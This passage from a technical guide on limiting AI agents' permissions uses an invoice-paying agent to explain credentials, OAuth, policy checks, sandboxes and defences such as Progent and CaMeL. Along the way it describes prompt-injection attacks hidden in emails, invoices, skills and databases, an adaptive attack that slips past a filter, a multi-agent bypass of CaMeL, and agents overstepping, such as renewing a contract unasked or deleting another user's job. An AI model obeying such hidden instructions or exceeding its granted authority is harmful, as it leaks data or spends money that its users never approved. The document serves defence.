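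Finally, the company sets expiry times. Each run's credentials expire when the run ends, and the permission to have an invoice agent lapses after, say, three months unless someone renews it. A standing credential is simpler to set up, but anyone who steals it can use it until somebody notices. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which is about coding agents, recommends having a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation, so that long-lived secrets don't leak through logs.

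| Permission | Limit | What the limit prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read one folder | Leaks of other mail; messages sent or deleted by the agent | A malicious invoice in the folder misleads the agent |
| Accounts | Create drafts | Changes to existing records, or their deletion | The bookkeeper misses an error in a draft |
| Supplier list | Read only | Fake suppliers; altered bank details | Staff add a fake supplier themselves |
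| Payment recipients | Existing suppliers, at the account on file | Payments to strangers | The agent overpays a supplier or pays twice |
| Payment amounts | $10,000 a day without approval | A large loss in one day | Smaller losses recur daily until someone notices |
| Credentials | Expire after each run | Later use of a stolen credential | Misuse during the run |

These limits on recipients and amounts can't control what a payment is for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that finds the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be an existing supplier and the price may be far below the daily limit, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would have recognised a new commitment and asked.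 The company could prevent this particular problem by allowing payments only against a purchase order that a person has raised.

### Delegated authorisation

The company also has to decide whose account the agent uses. Auth0's *Securing OpenClaw*, a checklist from a company that sells login software, recommends giving the agent its own credentials. The owner can then limit and revoke them without affecting any employee's access, and can tell from the logs whether the agent or an employee took an action. Giving the agent an employee's password is the quickest option, but the agent can then do everything the employee can, and the company can shut it out only by changing the password.

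Sometimes the data belongs to a person's account and the agent has to reach it there. The usual method is OAuth, a standard that lets a program act in someone's account without learning their password. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe how it works when an app connects to a Google account:

1. The app sends the user to Google's own login page and requests certain scopes. A scope is a named permission that covers a set of operations, such as reading calendar events.
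2. The user signs in and consents.
3. Google issues the app a temporary access token tied to those scopes.
4. The app attaches the token to each request it makes on the user's behalf.

Scopes are usually too coarse for the fourth step of the procedure. As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, a scope can let an agent make transfers but can't restrict it to sending $100 to Bob. A proposed extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can include details such as the amount and the recipient, but each transfer then needs its own authorisation, so the user has to confirm every one. For a limit like "existing suppliers, up to $10,000 a day", the company has to rely on the payment system's rules or on a policy check.

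Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A service can instead tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief needs the key as well. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes a test of such tokens in which the service handled all eight planned cases correctly, including a stolen token without its key and an attempt to reuse an old proof of possession of the key. Tying tokens to keys doesn't help against a manipulated agent, and neither does encrypting stored credentials.

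OpenAI's guide recommends issuing tokens in two stages. When an employee starts a task, the system creates a task token that records who asked, which agent is running and what the task permits. The agent's software then exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for one resource and action. For the invoice agent, one credential would allow it to read the mail folder and another to create drafts.

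### Keeping the agent's identity separate

If the agent signs in as Maria from finance, the bank's records show that Maria made the agent's payments. They should show that the invoice agent made them on her behalf. The bank could then apply both Maria's limits and the agent's, and the company could suspend the agent without interrupting her work.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) make the main proposal for giving agents their own identity in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. They treat an agent as a workload, a running program with its own identity. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential cryptographically tied to it. They call fixed API keys (long-lived passwords for programs) an "antipattern" because a key doesn't show who is using it and is hard to replace.

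The draft also forbids the language model from accessing any credentials. The surrounding software holds them and attaches them to a request after the model has proposed it. A prompt injection then can't make the model reveal a password, though it can still lead the agent to misuse one.

The standards for recording who acts for whom are less settled. An existing OAuth standard for exchanging tokens includes an "act" field, which names the party acting on the user's behalf. McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that there is still no consistent way to use this field across organisations. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed that the app name the agent when it asks for the user's consent, and that the agent prove its identity when it collects the token. The draft expired in February 2026, and the IETF lists it as inactive. *AI Agent Authorization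 Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would combine several OAuth extensions to cover both evidence of consent and delegation through chains of agents.

By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, so it has the best prospects of becoming a standard. However, the July draft explicitly left out how to translate an agent's "mission" into the permissions it should request, so whoever deploys the agent still has to do that.

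### One agent or several

A company can also divide the job between two agents, so that one reads invoices and drafts entries, and the other makes payments but never sees an email. An attacker's text then reaches only the agent that can't pay. Traficom describes a similar design, with small agents that each have only the tools for their part of the task. It adds that agents with fewer tools choose among them more accurately, but that a system of several agents is often harder to design, test and monitor.

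The division helps less than it seems to if the agents trust each other. The reader can still pass on a false amount, and the payer will pay it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking at the design stage how several agents' permissions might combine. For example, if one agent reads confidential files and another can email anyone, together they could leak the files.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a precise rule for passing on authority. Each agent has a scope S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the resources it may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data and X the combinations of actions it must not perform. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to one with scope S₂, the result is

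S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The second agent can therefore use only what both scopes allow, and the prohibitions of both apply. If the invoice reader has no right to pay, it cannot delegate that right, so the payer must get it from a person or coordinating program that has it. This prevents an attacker who controls the reader from using it to authorise payments.

### How much real agents exceed their needs

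Zhu and colleagues checked whether the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail requested more permissions than their advertised features required, and found that six did. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations, when a set covering 32 would have been enough. Its Google Calendar connector requested permissions covering 12 operations, and the minimum set covered 5. The extra permissions included changing and deleting emails and events, although ChatGPT presented the connectors as read-only. The study dates from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the settings since.

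Skills have a similar problem. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found that 6,590 of them, nearly one in ten, did things the user's task didn't call for. One skill, described as a tracker for focused work sessions, also included instructions for the agent to send its report, network settings and the user's command history to an outside Telegram account.

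Wu and colleagues count an action as excessive if the user's request doesn't authorise it, or if the task still succeeds without it. Their software maps a skill's instructions and code, generates realistic tasks, and reruns each one with the suspect action removed. It then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only for tasks that call for it. The rewrites cut excessive actions by 89%, and every legitimate task in the test still worked. The same action can be proper for one request and excessive for another, so a marketplace can't solve the problem just by labelling skills safe or unsafe.

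Developers often grant ordinary software more permissions than it needs, and this habit has carried over to agents. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) reports on 789 serverless applications, which are programs that run on a cloud provider's machines without a dedicated server. On average, developers had granted each application 683 permissions when it needed 2.4. A few extreme cases inflate that average, but the median application still had 9 permissions and needed 1.

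### Deriving permissions automatically

If people grant too much, software might calculate the minimum for them. Zhu and colleagues' system, MiniScope, does this in three stages. It first reads the service's documentation to find which operations each scope allows. The agent then submits a plan listing the operations it intends to perform. Finally, a solver picks the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, where the cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. In mathematical terms, it minimises

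Σ cost(v) · x(v),

where x(v) is 1 if the solver picks scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and at least one chosen scope must permit each planned operation. The solver is necessary because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one scope allows 24 of the 37 operations, so picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately can give a worse total.

Language models were less reliable than MiniScope at calculating the minimum permissions. The proprietary models that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2025 found the minimum 70–83% of the time, and the open models 20–34%. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time. But it calculates the minimum for the agent's plan, which may differ from what the user wanted, and it can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the agent already has.

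In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models an instruction and a computer's file system, and asked them to decide which files the agent could read, write or run. Across 120 tasks, leading models often left out permissions the task required while also granting ones it didn't. More reasoning time made each model more consistent in its own type of mistake. Models did better with a two-stage method, in which they first simulated the task and listed every permission it might need, then removed any they couldn't justify. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for the models that tended to grant too little, and reduced successful attacks for all the models.

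An attacker could also influence the estimate. To prevent this, the system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) predicts which permissions a coding agent will need before the agent has read any files or tool output. The agent cannot exceed those permissions at any point in the task. But the system has to guess what the task involves before anyone has looked at the code.

Sometimes a task has no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Either of two scopes is enough to read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, and neither scope contains the other. One covers 286 operations in 10 services but allows changes to BigQuery data. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. Which scope counts as narrower depends on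 whether the company worries more about damage or leaks.

Xu found this kind of tie in about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and in 3.2% of tasks on Google's. He generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates for real work could differ. When he offered six frontier models a list of sufficient permissions, they chose a minimal one 99% of the time. Together with the other studies, this result suggests that models are better at choosing from a complete list than at compiling one. Ordinary code could therefore compile the list. Xu also recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions.

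### When nobody knows the task in advance

The procedure works for the invoice agent because that agent does the same job every day. It works much less well for a request like "sort out my trip to Lisbon". The agent might only need to read a calendar, or it might discover a cancelled flight and need the airline's website, the user's email and a payment card. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that general-purpose agents also choose tools as they go and work across several systems. An estimate of the permissions made at the start can easily be too narrow or too broad.

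Narrow estimates also have drawbacks. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports a test of 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies. The effects on performance and expense varied by model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of least privilege should measure wrongly refused actions and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

An alternative is to start with few permissions and let the agent ask for more as it works. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends this. Xu compared this approach with planning all permissions in advance on 23,448 simulated Google workflows, and in about 99% of them both led to the same minimum set of permissions.

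Asking for permission can also expose an attack. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about next week's event. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. When the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope has to ask the user for full access to the mailbox. This is a strange request for a reply, and the user refuses. The user would not have had this warning if the agent had already held full access.

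MiniScope lets the user allow a permission once, for the session or always. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use by several types of user, and the agent had to ask the user about 18–60% of requests, depending on the type. A user who chose "always allow" every time soon stopped being asked, because the agent kept every permission it had asked for.

People may also approve too many actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. One group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, and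 the participants had personally approved 133 of them.

The group with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than a group that reviewed every action individually. The two designs differed in several ways, so the study doesn't isolate the reason. But an "ask" rule doesn't limit an agent's permissions. If a user already knows that an agent should never delete anything, removing the permission to delete is safer than planning to refuse each time.

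A compromise is to fix an outer limit in advance and allow requests only within it. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a ceiling for each role, a classifier that selects the permissions for the current task, and a list of permission combinations that no task may have. When a legitimate task goes beyond its limits, OpenAI advises pausing for a decision and preferring temporary permissions to permanent ones.

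Suppose a supplier starts sending a link to an online portal instead of attaching its invoices. The invoice agent has no web browser, so it stops and asks. The company could give it access to that one website for that one run. Or someone in finance could download the invoice and put it in the folder, which takes a minute and requires no new permission.

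## Enforcing permissions outside the model

Suppose the company with the invoice agent writes in the agent's prompt, "Never pay anyone who isn't an approved supplier." Like any instruction in a prompt, this can fail if a forged invoice overrides it or the model loses track of it during a long run. The instruction makes the agent less likely to propose paying an unapproved recipient, but a permission determines whether a proposed payment goes through.

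OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense." In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and a file in the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The agent may well try to follow them, but the repository's rules reject the unsafe change, and the agent's permissions let it propose code without merging it. The agent can still waste time or suggest something harmful, but its changes don't reach the live product.

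The limit also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. If the agent can edit the list of approved suppliers, or the settings of the software that checks the list, the limit again depends on the model's good behaviour. Having a second model review each action doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker may be able to mislead that model too. OpenAI treats such reviews as advisory and says they should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

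### One tool call through five layers

Suppose the agent reads an invoice for $4,800 and proposes the tool call `pay_supplier(supplier=1042, amount=4800)`. Five layers of software can stop the payment.

1. **The tool's argument limits.** The tool accepts a supplier number and a positive amount. It has no field for a bank account, so the agent can't supply one. At this point, the software checks only that the request has the right form.
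2. **The policy check.** This code compares the tool's name and arguments with the agent's rules, and finds supplier 1042 on the approved list. It can't see what the tool will do internally once it runs.
3. **The sandbox.** The payment tool is a program too, and the sandbox limits which files it can open and which other programs it can start. If someone had tampered with the tool, the sandbox could keep it away from the payroll files. It has no information about suppliers or invoices.
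4. **The network filter.** The tool now contacts the payment service. The filter allows connections to that service and refuses all others. It typically sees the destination but not the content, which is encrypted.
5. **The payment service.** The service checks the credential, looks up the supplier's bank account, adds the amount to the day's total and either pays or refuses. It can't tell whether the invoice behind the request was genuine.

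Each layer can block actions that the others miss. If a hidden instruction tells the agent to send the supplier list to a stranger, the payment service can't block the attempt because the request never goes through it. The policy check blocks the attempt if the agent uses a tool it has no permission for. But if the agent can run its own code, that code could upload the list, and only the sandbox and the network filter could stop it.

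According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers prevent agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already in a public index. This is meant to stop attackers from extracting private data by having an agent open a made-up address with the data at the end, since that address would not be in the index.

OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, a daily limit in the payment service applies to every request it receives, including any that bypassed the policy check.

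Existing products divide the layers differently. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* describes one setting for where tools run and another for which tools the agent may use. A third setting, "elevated", lets shell commands run outside the ordinary sandbox. This setting can't restore a tool that the tool policy denies, but its "full" mode skips approvals.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox for shell commands in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user chooses which files and internet domains the commands can reach. The operating system enforces those limits on each command and any programs it starts. Most commands can run without an approval request because the user has already set these limits.

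### A policy rule

A policy for the invoice agent could consist of two rules:

```
allow pay_supplier
  when supplier in approved_suppliers and amount <= 10000

forbid pay_supplier
  when supplier in approved_suppliers and amount > 10000
  fallback: ask a person
```

The policy check blocks any call that matches neither rule.

| Proposed call | Result | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pay supplier 1042 (approved) $4,800 | Allowed | The tool runs |
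| Pay supplier 1042 (approved) $12,000 | Referred | The call waits for a person's decision |
| Pay supplier 7731 (not approved) $50 | Blocked | The agent receives an error and continues with other invoices |
| Send an email | Blocked | The same, since no rule covers email |

Ordinary code evaluates the rules, so a call gets the same result no matter how persuasive the invoice was. But the check is limited by the information it has. The rules apply to each payment separately, so the payment service still has to enforce the daily total.

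### Progent: rules for each task

The example loosely follows the notation of *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a system that checks every tool call against rules like these. A general assistant's job changes with every request, so Progent has a language model write the rules for each task, while ordinary code controls how they can change.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

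1. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model writes an initial policy from the user's request. It allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack. This widens the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posting to that name. Progent applies this change automatically because it only removes permissions.
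4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the instruction fools the model that writes the rules, it will propose adding permission to send email. That is another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

To tell the two kinds of change apart, let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

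and otherwise it is an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true, tests this for all possible arguments at once. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if an attacker controls what the model proposes.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks.

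In these tests, the software approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. Even so, few attacks succeeded, mainly because the initial policy was restrictive. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, so a real user would have had few to judge.

With manual review of the policies, no attack succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would reject a malicious address. The result shows how well manual review could work if reviewers made good decisions, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary users would make them.

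*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hostile text in a tool's results could lead Progent to relax its own limits. The solver detects the change, but this helps only if the approver rejects it. Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not block false statements in the agent's answer. It also cannot stop an attack that stays within the task, such as persuading an AI travel agent to pick the attacker's hotel from several suitable ones. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks from their AgentDojo results.

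### CaMeL: keeping outside text away from the planner

With Progent, the model that chooses the agent's actions still reads hostile text, and the rules block the bad calls it proposes. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps that text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL uses two models. The planning model sees the user's request and tool descriptions, and writes a short program. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools.

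For the request about the plumber's invoice, the program might look like this:

```
emails  = search_mail(sender=plumber)
invoice = quarantined_model("Find the invoice", emails)
save_file(invoice, folder="Invoices")
send_email(to=plumber, text="I'll pay on Friday")
```

A special interpreter runs the program line by line. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward private messages, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. The planning model wrote the program before the search, so the email can't add a line to it.

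The email can still affect the values in the program, for example by tricking the quarantined model into picking the wrong attachment. The interpreter therefore records where each value came from and can apply policies based on that. One policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone without the right to read it. Outside text can also influence which branch the program takes if the planning model has written a condition such as "pay if the invoice is under $500, otherwise ask". An attacker can steer the program between these options but can't add a new one.

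CaMeL's main drawback is that its planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so developers have to document the exact format of everything the tools return. This also makes some requests nearly impossible to plan. If a user says "do everything on my to-do list", the steps are in the list, which the planning model isn't allowed to read.

### Comparing the two designs

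*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent and CaMeL on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. It also tested DRIFT, in which a model plans the agent's steps in advance and then judges whether each action fits the plan. The tests used a standard fixed attack and an adaptive one, in which another language model rewrites the hidden text over six rounds, guided only by how often earlier versions worked. The table gives averages over five smaller or cheaper models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

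| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 27.8% | 22.8% |
| Progent | 67% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| DRIFT | 54% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| CaMeL | 37% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

CaMeL stopped nearly everything but lost about half of the tasks. Progent lost far fewer tasks and let through more attacks. DRIFT did well against the fixed attack, but the adaptive attack more than doubled the success rate, probably because DRIFT relies on a model's judgement while the agent is running. (The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one against undefended agents. It had to produce new wording each time, and blunt commands often work better when nothing is filtering them.)

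Software that tries to detect malicious text did much worse under adaptive attack. PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of adaptive attacks succeeded. One of them was a bill with the attacker's bank account and a note that the payment details had changed. It contained nothing that looked like a command to an AI, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid. An attack like this would fail against the invoice agent because the payment service looks up the account itself.

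Progent reduced task completion much more on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended shopping, coding and everyday tasks. Adding it to an undefended agent cut the share of tasks completed from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive new policies, but they cite an earlier study in which CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any model.

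A newer system called ROPE did better there. It blocks a call when a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment, comes from outside text instead of the user, and it doesn't need a plan of the whole task. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of the AgentDyn tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 25%. Adaptive attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time with either model. ROPE has the same first author as *AutoDojo*, so an independent test would be valuable.

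Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL's restrictions. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published tests of systems in which one agent delegates work to several others. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, running each agent under CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

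CaMeL also had the least room to improve security for those two models. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, it cut successful attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. Without CaMeL, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded only 1.5% of the time, and attacks on GPT-5.5 never succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that these low rates may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark more than robust models, since large-scale adaptive testing has broken every frontier model it has covered. CaMeL's value for the newest models therefore depends on whether they face harder attacks than those in the benchmark.

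### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way around CaMeL. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work and a third sent messages. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

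The first two agents correctly handled the database text as untrusted data. But the coordinator then sent the messaging agent a request that consisted of "Send this summary to Julie" followed by the summary. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions. Its planning model read the hidden instruction, added an email to the program and leaked the data.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The coordinator can tell the messaging agent to "send the provided content to the recipient", with the content itself in a variable that the agent's planning model never sees. The interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output. This stopped all the attacks in the benchmark, including the few that had succeeded when CaMeL was applied to each agent separately. On the professional tasks, it reduced the success rate by a further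 3.2 points on average.

### How enforcement fails

The code that enforces permissions can have bugs. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories, or reports of flaws, about OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 77 concerned the part that checks commands against policy, and 39 the boundary of the container in which sandboxed tools run. OpenClaw relied on the underlying container software for isolation, so the sandbox's strength depended on how that software was set up. The total partly reflects how closely people were looking for flaws, since 73 came from one coordinated audit.

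A flaw in OpenClaw from January could let an attacker get past several layers at once. OpenClaw's control page accepted a server address from a web link without checking it, then sent that server the token that gives access to the agent. According to GitLab, an attacker who tricked a user into clicking such a link could use the token to change the sandbox and tool policy settings and then run privileged actions. This worked even if OpenClaw accepted connections only from the user's own computer, because the user's browser made the outgoing connection. The attack required no prompt injection, and neither Progent's rules nor CaMeL's planning would have helped if the attacker could turn them off.

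The Hacker News (2026) reported that the flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and that the maintainers fixed it in a release on 30 January. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published its database entry two days later. But the fix protects only people who install it. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites counts of roughly 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, more than 15,000 of them vulnerable to known flaws that let outsiders run code.

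Enforcement can also fail when a rule governs a tool that can do too many things. A rule about `pay_supplier` is easy to write because the tool does only one thing, but a shell can do almost anything, and its single argument is a line of text. A rule that forbids the delete command won't stop a Python script from deleting the same files, and a rule that allows Python allows whatever the script contains. The analysis of OpenClaw's advisories found that many flaws came from brittle assumptions about the wording of commands.

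OpenClaw now ties an approval to the exact command, the folder and the contents of the files involved. It won't run the command if any of these change after approval, or if it can't determine which files the command will use. This stops an attacker from swapping a script after a person approves it, but the person still has to understand what the script does.

It is safer to avoid the shell where possible. *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* (Zavodchik and Ganor, 2026) recommends replacing it with specific, pre-approved commands that run in isolation. A skill for organising files, for example, would have access to certain folders but not to the network. When an agent needs a shell, as most coding agents do, the sandbox and network filter have to provide most of the protection.

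Rules can also become too broad without anyone editing them. OpenAI notes that a connector that only reads data may gain the ability to write after an update. A policy that allows everything the connector offers gives the agent this new ability automatically, while one that lists each permitted operation by name blocks it until somebody reviews it.

The agent may also be able to reach credentials directly. Zavodchik and Ganor found that OpenClaw stored them as plain text in files on the user's computer, and that most installations ran with all of the user's rights. An agent with a shell could read those files. If the invoice agent found the payment service's credential this way, it could write its own program to contact the service without calling `pay_supplier`. The policy check would receive only a shell command, and the payment service would receive a request with a valid credential. OpenAI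 similarly warns that a shell with unrestricted internet access can bypass higher-level controls.

To prevent this, the company has to keep credentials out of reach of the agent's shell as well as the model. It also needs a way to cancel credentials already in use. After an incident, somebody has to both stop the agent's task and cancel its tokens because, as OpenAI points out, stopping the task doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens, and cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way.

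## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

The policy check on the invoice agent's tool calls can allow a call, forbid it or send it to a person for approval. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions to allow, which to forbid and which to send for approval. Requiring approval for every action would cause approval fatigue, and the agent would save little work.

Forbidding an action makes sense when it is dangerous and rarely part of the job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", which are actions the company's coding agent cannot take in automatic mode, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave automatic mode or run the command by hand.

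### Five criteria

Whether an action needs a person's approval should depend mainly on whether it can be reversed, how large the loss could be, how it affects third parties, how sensitive the data is and whether it changes the agent's own permissions.

Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sets three conditions for fully reversing an action. Someone must have a complete record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change in the meantime. A mistaken payment fails the second condition because the money comes back only if the recipient or the bank cooperates, and a disclosure fails the third because nobody can make the readers forget it. In tests with files that someone else had edited after the agent, restoring a backup brought back the original text but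 erased the later edits.

The loss from an action depends partly on how many people or systems it affects. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate factor from how harmful the content is, so an email to all employees is riskier than the same email to one employee.

Effects on third parties matter because a user can accept a risk to their own work but not to a colleague's. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else.

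Sensitive data includes personal records, business secrets and, above all, credentials.

A change to the agent's own permissions can look mild by the other four criteria. If the invoice agent raised its daily limit to $100,000, the change would weaken the check on every later payment, even though nobody would lose money at that moment and an administrator could reverse it in seconds.

For the invoice agent, the criteria might lead to these decisions:

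| Proposed action | Main consideration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Create a draft entry | A bookkeeper can delete it | Allow |
| Pay an existing supplier $900 | Hard to reverse, but small | Allow |
| Pay an existing supplier $12,000 | Hard to reverse and large | Ask |
| Email a supplier about a missing invoice | Nobody can recall it | Ask, if the agent has email at all |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Redirects every later payment | Forbid |
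| Raise its own daily limit | Weakens a later check | Forbid |

### Fixed lists and contextual rules

The simplest way to apply such criteria is to list the dangerous commands. Kunpeng's *Mandatory Manual Confirmation for All Critical/High-Risk Operations*, a page from Huawei's server-computing business, does this for OpenClaw. It requires a person to confirm commands that wipe a disk, change login settings, send passwords or keys elsewhere, create user accounts or alter the permissions on OpenClaw's core files.

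Persuasive text can't change a list, just as it can't change the invoice agent's policy rules, but lists have gaps. Kunpeng's examples of destructive commands include erasing the user's entire home folder but not deleting one folder of invoices, which might be the only folder the company cares about. The only command listed under "code injection" decodes text, and people often use it harmlessly. Other entries refer to "unknown hosts" and "suspicious binaries", so somebody still has to define "unknown" and "suspicious".

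Kunpeng's set-up instructions instead use OpenClaw's list of permitted commands, and any other command needs approval. This is safer because a person must approve any command that nobody anticipated. However, an entry can be too broad. One of Kunpeng's examples is `cat`, which displays a file's contents, including any passwords in it.

Official guidance differs in a similar way. CSA Singapore gives examples of actions that need approval: financial transactions, running code in production, deleting critical data and sending external communications. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* calls for a review step whenever an agent changes a system's state, unless the expected impact is "demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible". The Canadian wording covers an agent changing the opening hours on a company's website, which isn't among Singapore's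 examples.

Both kinds of list work poorly for actions whose risk depends on the circumstances. For example, `git push` uploads code, which is routine if the destination is the team's private repository but a leak if it is a public one. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now checks the destination before pushing, and checks for unsaved changes before running a command that could discard them.

Whether an action is allowed can depend on the authorisation in force, even when every detail of the action is the same. An employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is in force, but not after the manager revokes it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 scenarios like this, each with two contexts that permit the operation and two that forbid it. A list that considers only the operation gives the same answer in all four contexts, so it can't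 be right in more than half of them.

Ordinary code can sometimes check the context instead of a language model, for example by looking up delegations that the company records in a database. But it is hard to write rules that don't let too much through. Waghmare and Sufi advise relaxing a rule only for a narrow form of the action that is known to be safe, not just because a dangerous word is absent. A database query that begins with `SELECT`, for instance, usually only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something.

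### The expected-loss rule

When an action has a price, a company can calculate when to start asking. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, and c the cost of the review. Without review, the average loss is pL. With review, the company pays c and still loses L whenever a wrong action gets past the reviewer, so the average cost is c + p(1 − d)L. Review is worth its cost when

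p × L × d > c.

The reasoning is older than AI agents. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) used expected costs and benefits to decide when a scheduling assistant should act by itself and when it should ask. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that extracts figures from financial documents.

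Suppose that one in a thousand of the invoice agent's payments is wrong (p = 0.001), that a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones (d = 0.5), and that a review takes three minutes of a bookkeeper's time at $40 an hour (c = $2). These values are assumptions, and the company would have to measure its own. They give a threshold of

L = $2 / (0.001 × 0.5) = $4,000.

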